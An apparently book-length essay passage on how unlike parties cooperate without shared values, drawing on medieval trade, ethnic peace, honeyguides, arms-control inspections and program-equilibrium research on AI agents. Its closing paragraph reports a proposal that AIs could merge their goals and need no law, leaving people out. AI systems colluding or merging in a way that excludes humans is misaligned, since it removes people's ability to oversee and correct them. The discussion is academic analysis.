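Members of a cartel share a trade and often a language, so their dealings are weak evidence about cooperation across deeper differences. Some communities with different religions or ethnic origins have traded for generations, or at least left each other alone. Information about cheats might explain this, but so might similarities between the communities, courts, or each side's need for something only the other could provide. Historians still argue about several of these cases, mostly because the surviving documents fit more than one explanation.

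### Letters about dishonest agents

In the eleventh century the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt could not watch his agent in Sicily, who might steal the pepper or understate the price he had received for it. Hundreds of the traders' letters survive because a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo, kept old papers. The economist Avner Greif has long argued that the traders kept agents honest by spreading news about them, and *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012) defends this argument against its critics.

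A merchant's threat to dismiss a cheating agent is weak if the agent can easily find work with another merchant, and much stronger if every merchant refuses to hire him. But a merchant who has lost nothing needs a reason to turn away a capable agent. Greif argues that merchants would have to pay a known cheat more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent can steal 20 once, values next season's income at 0.8 of this season's, and has a 50 percent chance of losing his job after any season because routes change or merchants go bankrupt. An agent with a good name soon finds another job, so honest work at a wage of w is worth w/(1 − 0.8), or 5w, to him, and a wage of 4 is just enough to match the 20 he could steal. A known cheat won't find another job, so honest work is worth only w/(1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or about 1.67w, to him, and a merchant would have to pay him 12. Merchants therefore avoid known cheats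 out of self-interest, provided they expect other merchants to do the same.

About 15 percent of the text of the letters concerns other traders' behaviour. When people suspected Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, of embezzling a Maghribi's money, he complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that he could find nobody to go into business with. Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, an agent in Tunisia, reported that after a merchant in Egypt accused him of keeping the proceeds of a sale, his debtors conspired to withhold payment. Khallūf ben Mūsā in Palermo sold an associate's pepper at a low price, got a better price for his own, and shared the gain although no law required it. He was already planning to do less business with that associate, so he was probably protecting his reputation with other traders.

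Edwards and Ogilvie reject this account in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition that shunned cheats, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with distant agents. But they accept that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, which helped to enforce contracts informally.

Much of the dispute concerns how to read and count a few documents. Edwards and Ogilvie took one letter to mean that someone had accused Abūn in a court of law, but Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. In all the sources they cite, he finds at most four lawsuits between Maghribis over an agent's conduct, none of them in a Muslim court. They answer that Muslim courts kept records in Arabic script, which the synagogue had less reason to store. Greif points out that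 it stored many legal papers in both Hebrew and Arabic script. Of 105 legal documents about partnerships in one collection, about 35 concern long-distance trade, and none of these is clearly a lawsuit over an agent. Of the other 70, 22 reveal a legal dispute. This is evidence against a general loss of lawsuit records, though records from Muslim courts could still be missing.

A small number of lawsuits is also hard to interpret because, as Greif notes, people may seldom sue either when courts are useless or when courts deter cheating well. In one case a merchant waited about ten years before suing a partner who had sent him neither money nor accounts, which suggests that he did not expect much from a court. But Greif accepts that courts made cheating public and helped to define it, and Goldberg (2012) describes the same merchants using both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters are good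 evidence that news about an agent changed how third parties treated him, but weaker evidence that this would have worked without courts.

The traders also shared a religion and rarely hired agents outside it. Greif counts six to ten Muslim agents and partners in his critics' sources and at least 550 Maghribis, although Jews and Muslims cooperated a great deal in other business. He thinks outsiders had less to lose from a bad reputation among the Maghribis because they did not expect other Maghribis to hire them later. Similarity therefore seems to have mattered because it determined who heard the news and who could hope for more work.

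Genoese merchants relied more on courts and shared little news about agents. Between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18 percent of the value that went abroad through agents. Courts may therefore open trade to outsiders more easily than gossip does. The comparison is rough, however, because the Genoese figures come from notaries' registers and the Maghribi ones mostly from private letters.

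### Coral for diamonds

Gossip can also cross religious lines. Trivellato's *The Familiarity of Strangers* (2009) reconstructs the business of Ergas and Silvera, a firm of Sephardic Jews (Jews whose ancestors came from Spain and Portugal) in the Italian port of Livorno. The partners traded Mediterranean coral for Indian diamonds by writing to Hindu merchants in Goa and Italian Christians in Lisbon. Portugal ruled Goa and banned Judaism, so the partners probably could not have gone there to sue anyone.

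In *Familles, réseaux et confiance*, a review of the book, Calafat (2011) asks what guarantees merchants needed before dealing with complete strangers. Information and mutual need probably provided most of them. The firm left 13,670 business letters from 1706 to 1746, and an agent in Goa who wanted more coral had good reason to keep his correspondents satisfied. Manuals of the period taught merchants how to write business letters, so merchants of different faiths could write to each other in a form both understood.

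The partners did rely on marriage and kinship in their trade with Aleppo, according to a Primo Levi Center notice of the book, but in London they preferred the larger Sephardic merchants to their own Ergas relatives. Likeness may have mattered more when they were entrusting more to someone. An agent who sells one shipment on commission can steal only that shipment, whereas a partner abroad may be able to commit the whole firm's money. The firm collapsed after a badly judged attempt to sell a 66-carat rough diamond.

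### A judge who keeps a list

Thousands of merchants who meet only occasionally cannot easily keep up with one another's reputations by letter. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) proposed an easier method, which they associated with the Champagne fairs in medieval France. In their model, a private judge with no power to seize goods or imprison anyone keeps a list of traders who have not paid the damages he awarded against them.

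Suppose a Flemish cloth seller and an Italian buyer meet for the first time. If both trade honestly, each gains 10. If only one cheats, he gains 20 and the other loses 10.

1. Each pays the judge 1 to ask whether the other has failed to pay an earlier award. If so, they do not trade.
2. If neither is on the list, they trade. When both are honest, each is left with 10 − 1 = 9.
3. If the seller cheats, the buyer pays 2 to complain. The judge examines the evidence and awards him 15 in damages.
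4. The seller must pay or go on the list. If he goes on the list, he loses 9 at every later fair because nobody will trade with him. With a discount factor of 0.8, those losses are worth 9 × 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 36, so he pays the 15.

The seller can work out in advance that cheating would leave him with 20 − 15 = 5, less than the 10 he gets from honest trade, so he deals honestly. The judge hears complaints only from traders who consulted him before the deal, so a buyer who skipped this to save the fee of 1 would have no remedy, and a seller who knew this would cheat him.

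The damages must be above 10 to deter cheating. If they were above 36, the cheat would refuse to pay, and victims would have no reason to spend 2 on a complaint. Even damages of 15 would not deter a trader whose discount factor is below 0.625, for example because he does not plan to return. The judge must also be honest, and traders must not be able to return under new names. But the traders need no shared religion, language or circle of friends, and need to know very little about each other. In theory, then, a reliable list can replace similarity between traders as long as they want to come back.

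The history is less favourable to the theory. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), find that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs rose and declined with the policies of the public authorities. Naked Capitalism's *Medieval Champagne Fairs* (2015) says that a public court operated throughout each fair and that there were no private judges. The model is still useful to someone designing a system of records, but the fairs are poor evidence that such a system can work without a government behind it.

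### Groups that punish their own members

A trader can usually name the person who cheated him, but someone who loses a goat to a thief from the next valley may know only where the thief came from. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, James Fearon and David Laitin (1996) asked how ethnic groups can live in peace when victims may not be able to identify the culprit and the state does little to protect them.

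In Fearon and Laitin's model, people meet in random pairs, sometimes with someone from their own group and sometimes with someone from the other group, and each meeting is a prisoner's dilemma. People know how members of their own group have behaved but cannot tell outsiders apart. Two equilibria (patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone) can keep the peace. In a *spiral equilibrium*, a single offence makes both groups stop cooperating with each other, and fear of this outcome restrains everyone. In an *in-group policing equilibrium*, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's group to identify and punish him.

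A simplified version shows when each threat works. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and one meeting in twenty is with an outsider. Cheating an outsider gains 2 points. If the groups then stop cooperating for good, the cheat loses 2 points in each later meeting with an outsider, for an expected discounted loss of 2 × 0.05 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9 points. This is less than the 2 points he gains, so he cheats.

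Suppose his own group punishes him for one round. If his next meeting is within the group, he must cooperate while the other person defects, so he gets 0 instead of 3. His expected loss is 0.95 × 0.9 × 3, or about 2.6, which is enough to deter him. As with one-round punishment between two players, the punisher gains by carrying it out, and the offender does better to accept it. If one meeting in five is with an outsider, he loses 3.6 under the spiral threat and about 2.2 under in-group policing, so either threat deters him.

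The two arrangements differ most when something goes wrong by accident. Suppose two towns have 1,000 dealings a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending badly because somebody was drunk or misunderstood. The chance of a year without an incident is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. In most years, then, an accident would set off a spiral that harmed everyone, whereas in-group policing would penalize only the offender.

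In-group policing requires very little information to pass between the groups, because victims do not need to know which outsider wronged them. But the offender's group has to find out what he did, so in practice victims need someone on the other side who will listen to a complaint. Likeness within each group may help, because people in a close-knit community know each other's business. Two such communities can therefore keep the peace without resembling each other, and a policy that weakened both to mix them might do harm.

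A group may also be unwilling to punish a member for robbing outsiders, and the less selfish enforcers in Kampala were less strict in ethnically mixed groups. In the model, people punish the robber because they expect everyone else to do so, but they could equally expect that nobody will, and the peace would then fail.

Fearon and Laitin also found fewer than three violent conflicts in postcolonial Africa for every thousand pairs of ethnic groups that could have fought. This is good evidence that ethnic difference seldom leads to violence by itself, but much weaker evidence for either of their mechanisms, because some governments keep order and many pairs of groups have little to fight about. The figure is also a count of conflicts rather than deaths, and a single civil war can kill a great many people.

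### Services that nobody could seize

Mutual need can protect a minority even when nobody enforces peace. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports. Muslims there had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus could not easily copy. Rocking Our Priors' *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*, the page for an interview with Jha, lists his conditions for peaceful cooperation. The groups must provide complementary services, those services must be hard to seize or copy, and the more vulnerable group must be able to stop work or leave.

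Suppose a Muslim shipper's contacts overseas earn 8 a year, of which local Hindu merchants receive 4. With a discount factor of 0.8, the merchants' share is worth 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. Seizing his cargo would gain them 12 once but end that income, because they cannot run the route without him, so they do better to leave him alone. His contacts are like the work that Grace's ants could do but nobody could force them to do. If the merchants could run the route themselves, the whole income would be worth 40 to them, and they would have no selfish reason to share it, even if they had better information about the shipper.

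*Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* reports that the medieval ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns between 1850 and 1950, although their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone as other towns. Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade two centuries before 1850, so the original need for Muslim shipping cannot fully explain the difference.

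Jha attributes it to local institutions that grew up to support medieval trade and outlasted it, and supports this with evidence from households. Ports may also have differed from other towns in ways that are hard to measure, for example by attracting people already comfortable with strangers. If Jha is right, mutual need started the cooperation, and local institutions helped it survive when the need weakened.

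### Failures that left few records

The surviving records probably make trade between strangers look easier than it was. Suppose 100 pairs of unlike merchants try to do business. Twenty succeed and exchange 200 letters per pair, while the other 80 give up after five. The archives contain 4,000 letters from successful pairs and 400 from failed ones. A historian who picked letters at random would find a successful pair ten times out of eleven, although four attempts in five had failed. Historians also need plenty of documents to study a firm closely, so they are more likely to choose one that lasted.

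Records of violence have the opposite bias, because newspapers and court files record riots but rarely mention neighbours who get along. Fearon and Laitin partly avoid this problem by counting groups that could have fought and did not, and Jha partly avoids it by including towns that had no riots. For the trade with Goa, nobody knows how many other Livorno firms lost their first shipment of coral and never tried again. The success of Ergas and Silvera shows that such trade was possible, but not how often strangers who tried it would succeed.

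### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

Researchers can count failures as well as successes in an experiment, and they have tested cooperation between partners far less alike than any two merchants. The greater honeyguide is an African bird that leads people to wild bees' nests. Honeyguides are very good at finding nests and can digest beeswax, which most vertebrates cannot, but they use people to get it (Spottiswoode, *One good turn*, 2017). The people want the honey. *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (University of Cambridge, 2016) describes a call that the birds use to attract people and another that honey-hunters use to attract the birds.

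In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016) tested the hunters' call in Mozambique against other human and animal sounds of similar loudness.

| Sound | Chance that a honeyguide leads the hunters | Chance that they find a nest this way |
|---|---|---|
| Other human or animal sounds | About 33% | 17% |
| Honey-hunters' call | 66% | 54% |

By these figures, when a bird led the hunters, they found a nest about four fifths of the time after the special call and about half the time after another sound. The call therefore seems to do more than attract a bird, and may also help keep it cooperating during the search.

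Honeyguides and honey hunters are unlike each other and share no values or courts. They cooperate through a simple signal because each needs the other. But neither has much reason to mislead the other. A bird gets no wax by leading people to an empty tree, and a hunter who calls without meaning to follow only wastes his time. They also have little to quarrel over, because the bird wants the wax and the hunters want the honey. If the hunters wanted the wax as well, they could take all of it, and the bird could do little except ignore them the next time they called.

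## Inspecting an enemy without exposing yourself

Unlike honeyguides and honey-hunters, the United States and the Soviet Union had many conflicting interests, and they kept nuclear missiles aimed at each other while negotiating how many to build. Their arms treaties are therefore one of the hardest tests of whether reliable information can replace shared values.

### Information or a shared identity

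The political scientist Robert Keohane tried to explain why selfish governments set up institutions, first in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) and later in *After Hegemony* (1984). He distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each side's selfish policy already suits the other and nobody needs to communicate. Governments need to cooperate only when their policies clash, and each must then adjust its policy to take account of what the other wants. In *After Hegemony* he argues that institutions help them do this by supplying information, making deals easier to negotiate and linking one issue to another. His main cases are money, trade and oil, where a government that misjudges its partner loses income, whereas one that misjudges an arms treaty may lose a war.

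In 1957, Karl Deutsch and his colleagues gave a different account of peace. They studied "security communities", groups of countries such as the United States and Canada whose people are confident that they will not settle their disputes by war. Deutsch thought this confidence rests on compatible political values and a feeling of belonging together, and later scholars such as Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett put even more weight on shared identity. But Deutsch also thought information matters, because members must be able to predict each other's behaviour and respond to each other's messages.

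Canada is at peace with the United States and does not ask to inspect American missile silos. States with that kind of peace do not need arms control, so we cannot use arms control to show that information produces such a peace, but we can use it to learn whether enemies are able to limit their weapons without one.

### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, and admit each other's inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused. American officials had not wanted Soviet inspectors in their weapons plants either. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a similar deal became possible later because satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

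The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles. Coe and Vaynman explain that negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count silos but could not reliably count missiles. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them, so neither government had to believe the other's figures.

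Better satellite monitoring was probably necessary for the agreement, but the Soviet Union may also have agreed because it had less to lose by then. A freeze in 1964 would have left it with far fewer missiles than the United States, while by 1972 it had more land-based ones.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Satellites could not check this ban well enough, because the missiles sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. Critics in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since it would have let Soviet officers inspect a breakfast-cereal factory. They were more worried about exposing stealth technology and radar, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

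The final treaty allowed less. Each side declared its missile sites and the dimensions and weights of its missiles. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012), the United Nations published the treaty with photographs and the coordinates of bases. Inspectors then checked these declarations, watched missiles being destroyed and made short-notice visits, limited at first to 20 a year. Each side could also keep up to 30 people permanently outside one of the other's factories. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the totals.

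| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | 31 | 133 |
| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | 846 | 1,846 |
| Inspections carried out, 1988–2001 | 851 | 540 |

In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the American team at the first destruction of a Soviet missile. His inspectors were measuring an SS-20 when a storm broke, and several of them climbed into its canister to get out of the rain.

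Soviet leaders had long refused to let in foreign inspectors. Coe and Vaynman find that the leaders changed their minds partly because they came to think their generals were hiding incompetence rather than military secrets. At a 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, but the political leaders outvoted him.

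Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty specified, but the ban was permanent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* records that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013 and formally withdrew in 2019. Russia denied breaking the treaty. American intelligence had evidently found, without inspectors, what it considered a breach, but six years of complaints did not restore compliance.

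The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This fits the INF case fairly well. Withdrawal was also a weak punishment, because it freed Russia to openly deploy the kind of missile it had allegedly built in secret. The treaty still removed 2,692 missiles, so its collapse does not show that the inspections were useless.

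### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

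In the 1990s, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of biological weapons, even though it was unsure whether the whole Soviet programme had gone. According to a history that Coe and Vaynman cite, its main reason was to protect its own biodefence work. An inspector who learns which diseases a country can protect its soldiers against also learns which diseases they are still vulnerable to.

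### When proof of compliance helps an attacker

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the monitoring it requires can put the inspected state at risk. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can let the other side in to look. With enough access, inspectors would notice any cheating at once, and trust would be unnecessary. But for a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They call the conflict between these two conditions the transparency-security trade-off.

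Suppose state B promises to stop building a missile and lets inspectors from state A visit a share m of its sites. The inspectors catch a breach with probability m. Secret missiles would gain B 6 points if A missed them, but B would lose 4 if A found them. B keeps its promise if the expected loss from cheating, 4m, is at least the expected gain, 6(1 − m), so m must be at least 0.6.

The visits also show A where to aim. Keeping the deal is worth 5 to A, while a surprise attack is worth 2 + 4m. A will keep the deal if the attack is worth no more than 5, so m can be at most 0.75. Any share between 60 and 75 percent will therefore work.

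Now suppose the same sites contain B's air defences, so that an attack is worth 2 + 6m. B can then safely open at most half of its sites, but A still needs to see 60 percent. The two states cannot reach a deal, although both would be better off with one. The table shows what could make a deal possible.

| Situation | Least B must open | Most B can open safely |
|---|---|---|
| Visits reveal little else (attack worth 2 + 4m) | 60% | 75% |
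| Visits reveal air defences (attack worth 2 + 6m) | 60% | 50% |
| The same, but satellites alone catch half of all breaches | 20% | 50% |
| The same, but undetected cheating gains B only 3 | 43% | 50% |
| The same, but a device halves what visits reveal about other things | 60% | 100% |

Coe and Vaynman's own model is more realistic, since the states bargain repeatedly and A can also respond by building more weapons. They prove that a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only compliance, however tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because A cannot credibly promise to ignore what else its inspectors see.

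### Evidence from Iraq and the interwar years

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed United Nations inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, point out that nearly all the obstructed visits were to places connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service had also hidden Iraq's weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to inspect it.

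Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. Customers can infer that a salesman who won't discuss his product's quality is hiding a defect, but these officials could not be sure what Saddam wanted to hide, because he might only have been protecting his life.

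Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war. That is probably too confident, because some American leaders wanted Saddam gone for other reasons as well. But the case is good evidence that a state with nothing illegal to hide may refuse inspections.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. A battleship takes years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty was sure that it would soon hear about a new one. Aircraft were harder to monitor, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked, as they had in Germany after 1918, but British ministers feared that inspections would reveal how low Britain's military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". They worried that enemies would see this weakness, and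 that France, an ally, might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

Spying probably gave the navies less assurance than they believed. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent over its announced size, and cites a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The Admiralty thought that small excesses did not matter and that it would notice large ones, but 20 percent is hard to dismiss as small.

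Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings, including the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause all that spending. They also judge the severity of the trade-off largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike a treaty may exaggerate the danger of inspections.

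### Showing less while proving enough

Since the trade-off depends on what inspectors learn besides whether a state is complying, negotiators have looked for ways to show them less. In 1984 American officials disagreed about a draft ban on chemical weapons that would have opened every government facility to inspection. The Defense Department supported this, but the State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies did not want to give the Soviet Union access to unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention eventually adopted *managed access*, which lets the host cover equipment, put away papers and limit inspectors to rooms they pick at random. The host must then try to answer the inspectors' concerns another way.

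Inspecting randomly chosen rooms can reveal a lot about compliance while leaving most of a building unseen. Suppose a site has 30 rooms and the host is making weapons in three of them. Inspectors who pick 10 rooms at random will miss all three with probability (20 × 19 × 18)/(30 × 29 × 28), or about 28 percent, so they catch the host 72 percent of the time after seeing a third of the rooms. This works only if the host can't move the evidence after learning which rooms were picked, and if the inspectors can recognise a weapon.

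An *information barrier* is a device that measures something secret and reveals only the answer to an agreed question. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked much the same from outside. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. Coe and Vaynman describe an X-ray device, developed by American engineers for the factory gate, that could check the second stage without opening the missile's canister.

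Both sides have to trust such a device. The host may fear that it records more than agreed, and the inspectors may fear that the host has tampered with it. The Soviet Union later complained that the images at Votkinsk were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed. Each side could pick one of several identical devices at random and take it apart. This would make tampering riskier, though it might not reveal a very well hidden fault.

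A third party can also inspect and report only whether the state is complying, much as a statistical bureau gave the copper cartel totals without individual sales. This can remove the trade-off, but only if, as Coe and Vaynman point out, each side believes that the inspectors will report a breach and that the other side has not planted spies among them. The United Nations was supposed to be such a third party in Iraq, but after the CIA had used UN teams to spy, Saddam had little reason to believe that the next team would be different.

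States can also limit something that is easy to check. Plants that make the material for nuclear weapons are large and few, while the work of turning that material into bombs is small enough to hide at many military bases. A ban on making the material therefore needs less intrusive inspections than a ban on building bombs. Coe and Vaynman think this explains why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but none at the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

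A wider ban can also be easier to check, but it may sacrifice too many civilian uses. The interwar powers could in theory have banned all motor vehicles, and inspectors would then not have had to tell army lorries from civilian ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) study this dilemma in general, where states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses.

### Whether the states agreed to much

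Limiting only what is easy to check may leave the most important weapons unrestricted. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue more broadly that states may have a good record of complying with treaties because they choose ones that require little of them. In their analogy, a school board cuts orchestras' rehearsals, and the orchestras play no more wrong notes than before. A board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

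Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of a treaty as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can support a 5 percent cut in tariffs, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so deterring it requires a larger penalty.

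SALT was shallow by this measure. The United States was not building any new silos in 1972, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had already started. Both could add missiles on submarines and improve their existing missiles. A second SALT agreement, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. That two enemies kept to such limits is weak evidence that information can support demanding agreements. But a shallow agreement can still be useful, because a government that can count its rival's silos has less reason to build extra missiles in case the rival has more than it thinks.

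The INF Treaty is more of a problem for the objection because it eliminated a whole class of weapons without any formal penalty for cheating. Downs and colleagues accept that the treaty looks deep, but reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what the country would have done without it. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. A follower of Deutsch could add that the two sides' values were already converging under Mikhail Gorbachev.

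These explanations may be partly right, but they cannot easily account for the inspections. Less than a month before the signing, senior officials from both sides were still arguing about verification, although they had already agreed on the limits. If they had trusted each other's intentions, they would have had much less to argue about. Gorbachev's new aims probably made him willing to give up the missiles, and the inspections let the Americans rely on his promise.

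The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, doubt that treaties need much enforcement. They think states that break treaties usually do so because the terms are unclear, they lack the means to comply, or circumstances have changed. They add that a high chance of discovery deters deliberate cheating even without sanctions, because a state that expects to be caught expects to gain less from cheating.

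Trade history suggests that deeper deals need more than this. Under the postwar trade rules, members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member opposed it. The Chayeses' argument is strongest when a weapon is useful only while it stays secret, or when the victim has time to match it. It is weaker when the cheat can keep most of the gain after being caught, as Russia could with its missile.

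## Setting up cooperation between AI agents

Someone who can read a computer program's code, and who knows that it will run unchanged, can sometimes work out exactly what it will do, whereas no inspector can read a government's intentions. Software therefore lets us separate how alike agents are from what they know about each other more cleanly than experiments on people can.

### Programs that read each other

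In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the first player gets at most 1. Both players therefore do best to keep the program, even though they play only once and no court enforces cooperation.

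This program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it is very fragile. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost never end up with identical code.

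*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) proposed a program called FairBot that relies on information instead. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

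1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each will cooperate. P is then true.
3. Step 2 uses only the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both programs find a proof and cooperate, and each player gets 3.

FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. No program can exploit FairBot as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

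Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or different systems of logic, and the players who submit them need not care about each other. This is probably the clearest example of information replacing both likeness and shared values, but the code also commits the player who submits it. If Hume's farmer Alan could give Fiona a machine that was certain to harvest her corn, she could safely help him first. But if he could reprogram it after she had helped, reading its code beforehand would not protect her.

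FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would score 5 instead of 3. Bárász and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

Another program uses no proofs. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 percent, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. Two such programs would simulate each other simulating each other, but each step has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain, so it lasts about 20 steps on average. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) finds that programs of this kind can cooperate with proof-based ones, so designers don't have to agree on one method in advance.

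### The limits of proof and readable code

The original FairBot has no limit on how long it can search for a proof. Critch extended the result to programs that can examine only proofs up to a certain length, provided that the limit is high enough. But if the other program is too complicated for FairBot to prove anything about it, FairBot defects, even if the other program would have cooperated.

This is a serious problem for modern AI systems, which are mostly neural networks, made up of huge numbers of learned values called weights. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large network will do. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, add that a network reading another network's weights would need an input at least as large as itself, while most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Owners also rarely let rivals see everything,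 and a player who sees some code must still check that it is the code that will run.

Full transparency can also allow too many program equilibria. In some, one player always cooperates while the other sometimes defects, and in others both do worse than they would without reading any code. The players may then disagree about which one to aim for, as the two friends did about which concert to attend.

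### Cooperation from a similarity score

Oesterheld and colleagues show that programs can cooperate with much less information. In their model, each program sees only a number that measures how differently the two programs make the current decision.

Suppose cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives the defector 1. If both players cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; and a lone defector gets 4. Each player chooses a threshold for her program. The program receives a reported difference, which is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1 that differs for each program. It cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than its own threshold.

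If both players choose a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player lowers hers to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so her program defects 20 percent of the time and the other program defects 10 percent of the time. She gains 0.2 points on average from her own program's defections and loses 0.3 from the other program's, which leaves her with 2.9 instead of 3, so she does better to stay similar.

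Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable score of how similarly two programs decide can support every cooperative outcome that full access to their code can. This is a good argument for basing cooperation on similar decision-making, which even players with opposed interests can deliberately choose. Information is still necessary, because both programs must receive a reliable score.

Learning to cooperate this way was harder than the theory suggests. The researchers trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each and mutual defection −5. In 26 runs without special preparation, the networks generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs cooperated at least partly. The average payoff was −2.77, a little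 over halfway from defection to cooperation. These pairs cooperated almost fully at first, but somewhat less as each network learned to respond to the other.

### Merging goals

AI systems might also acquire shared values on purpose. The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that two AIs could merge into one agent whose goal is a weighted average of theirs. The merged agent would have no partner to betray, so the commitment problem would disappear. This challenges Hanson's hope for a law that robots and people share, because AIs that could merge might have little use for law, and people would be left out of the merger.

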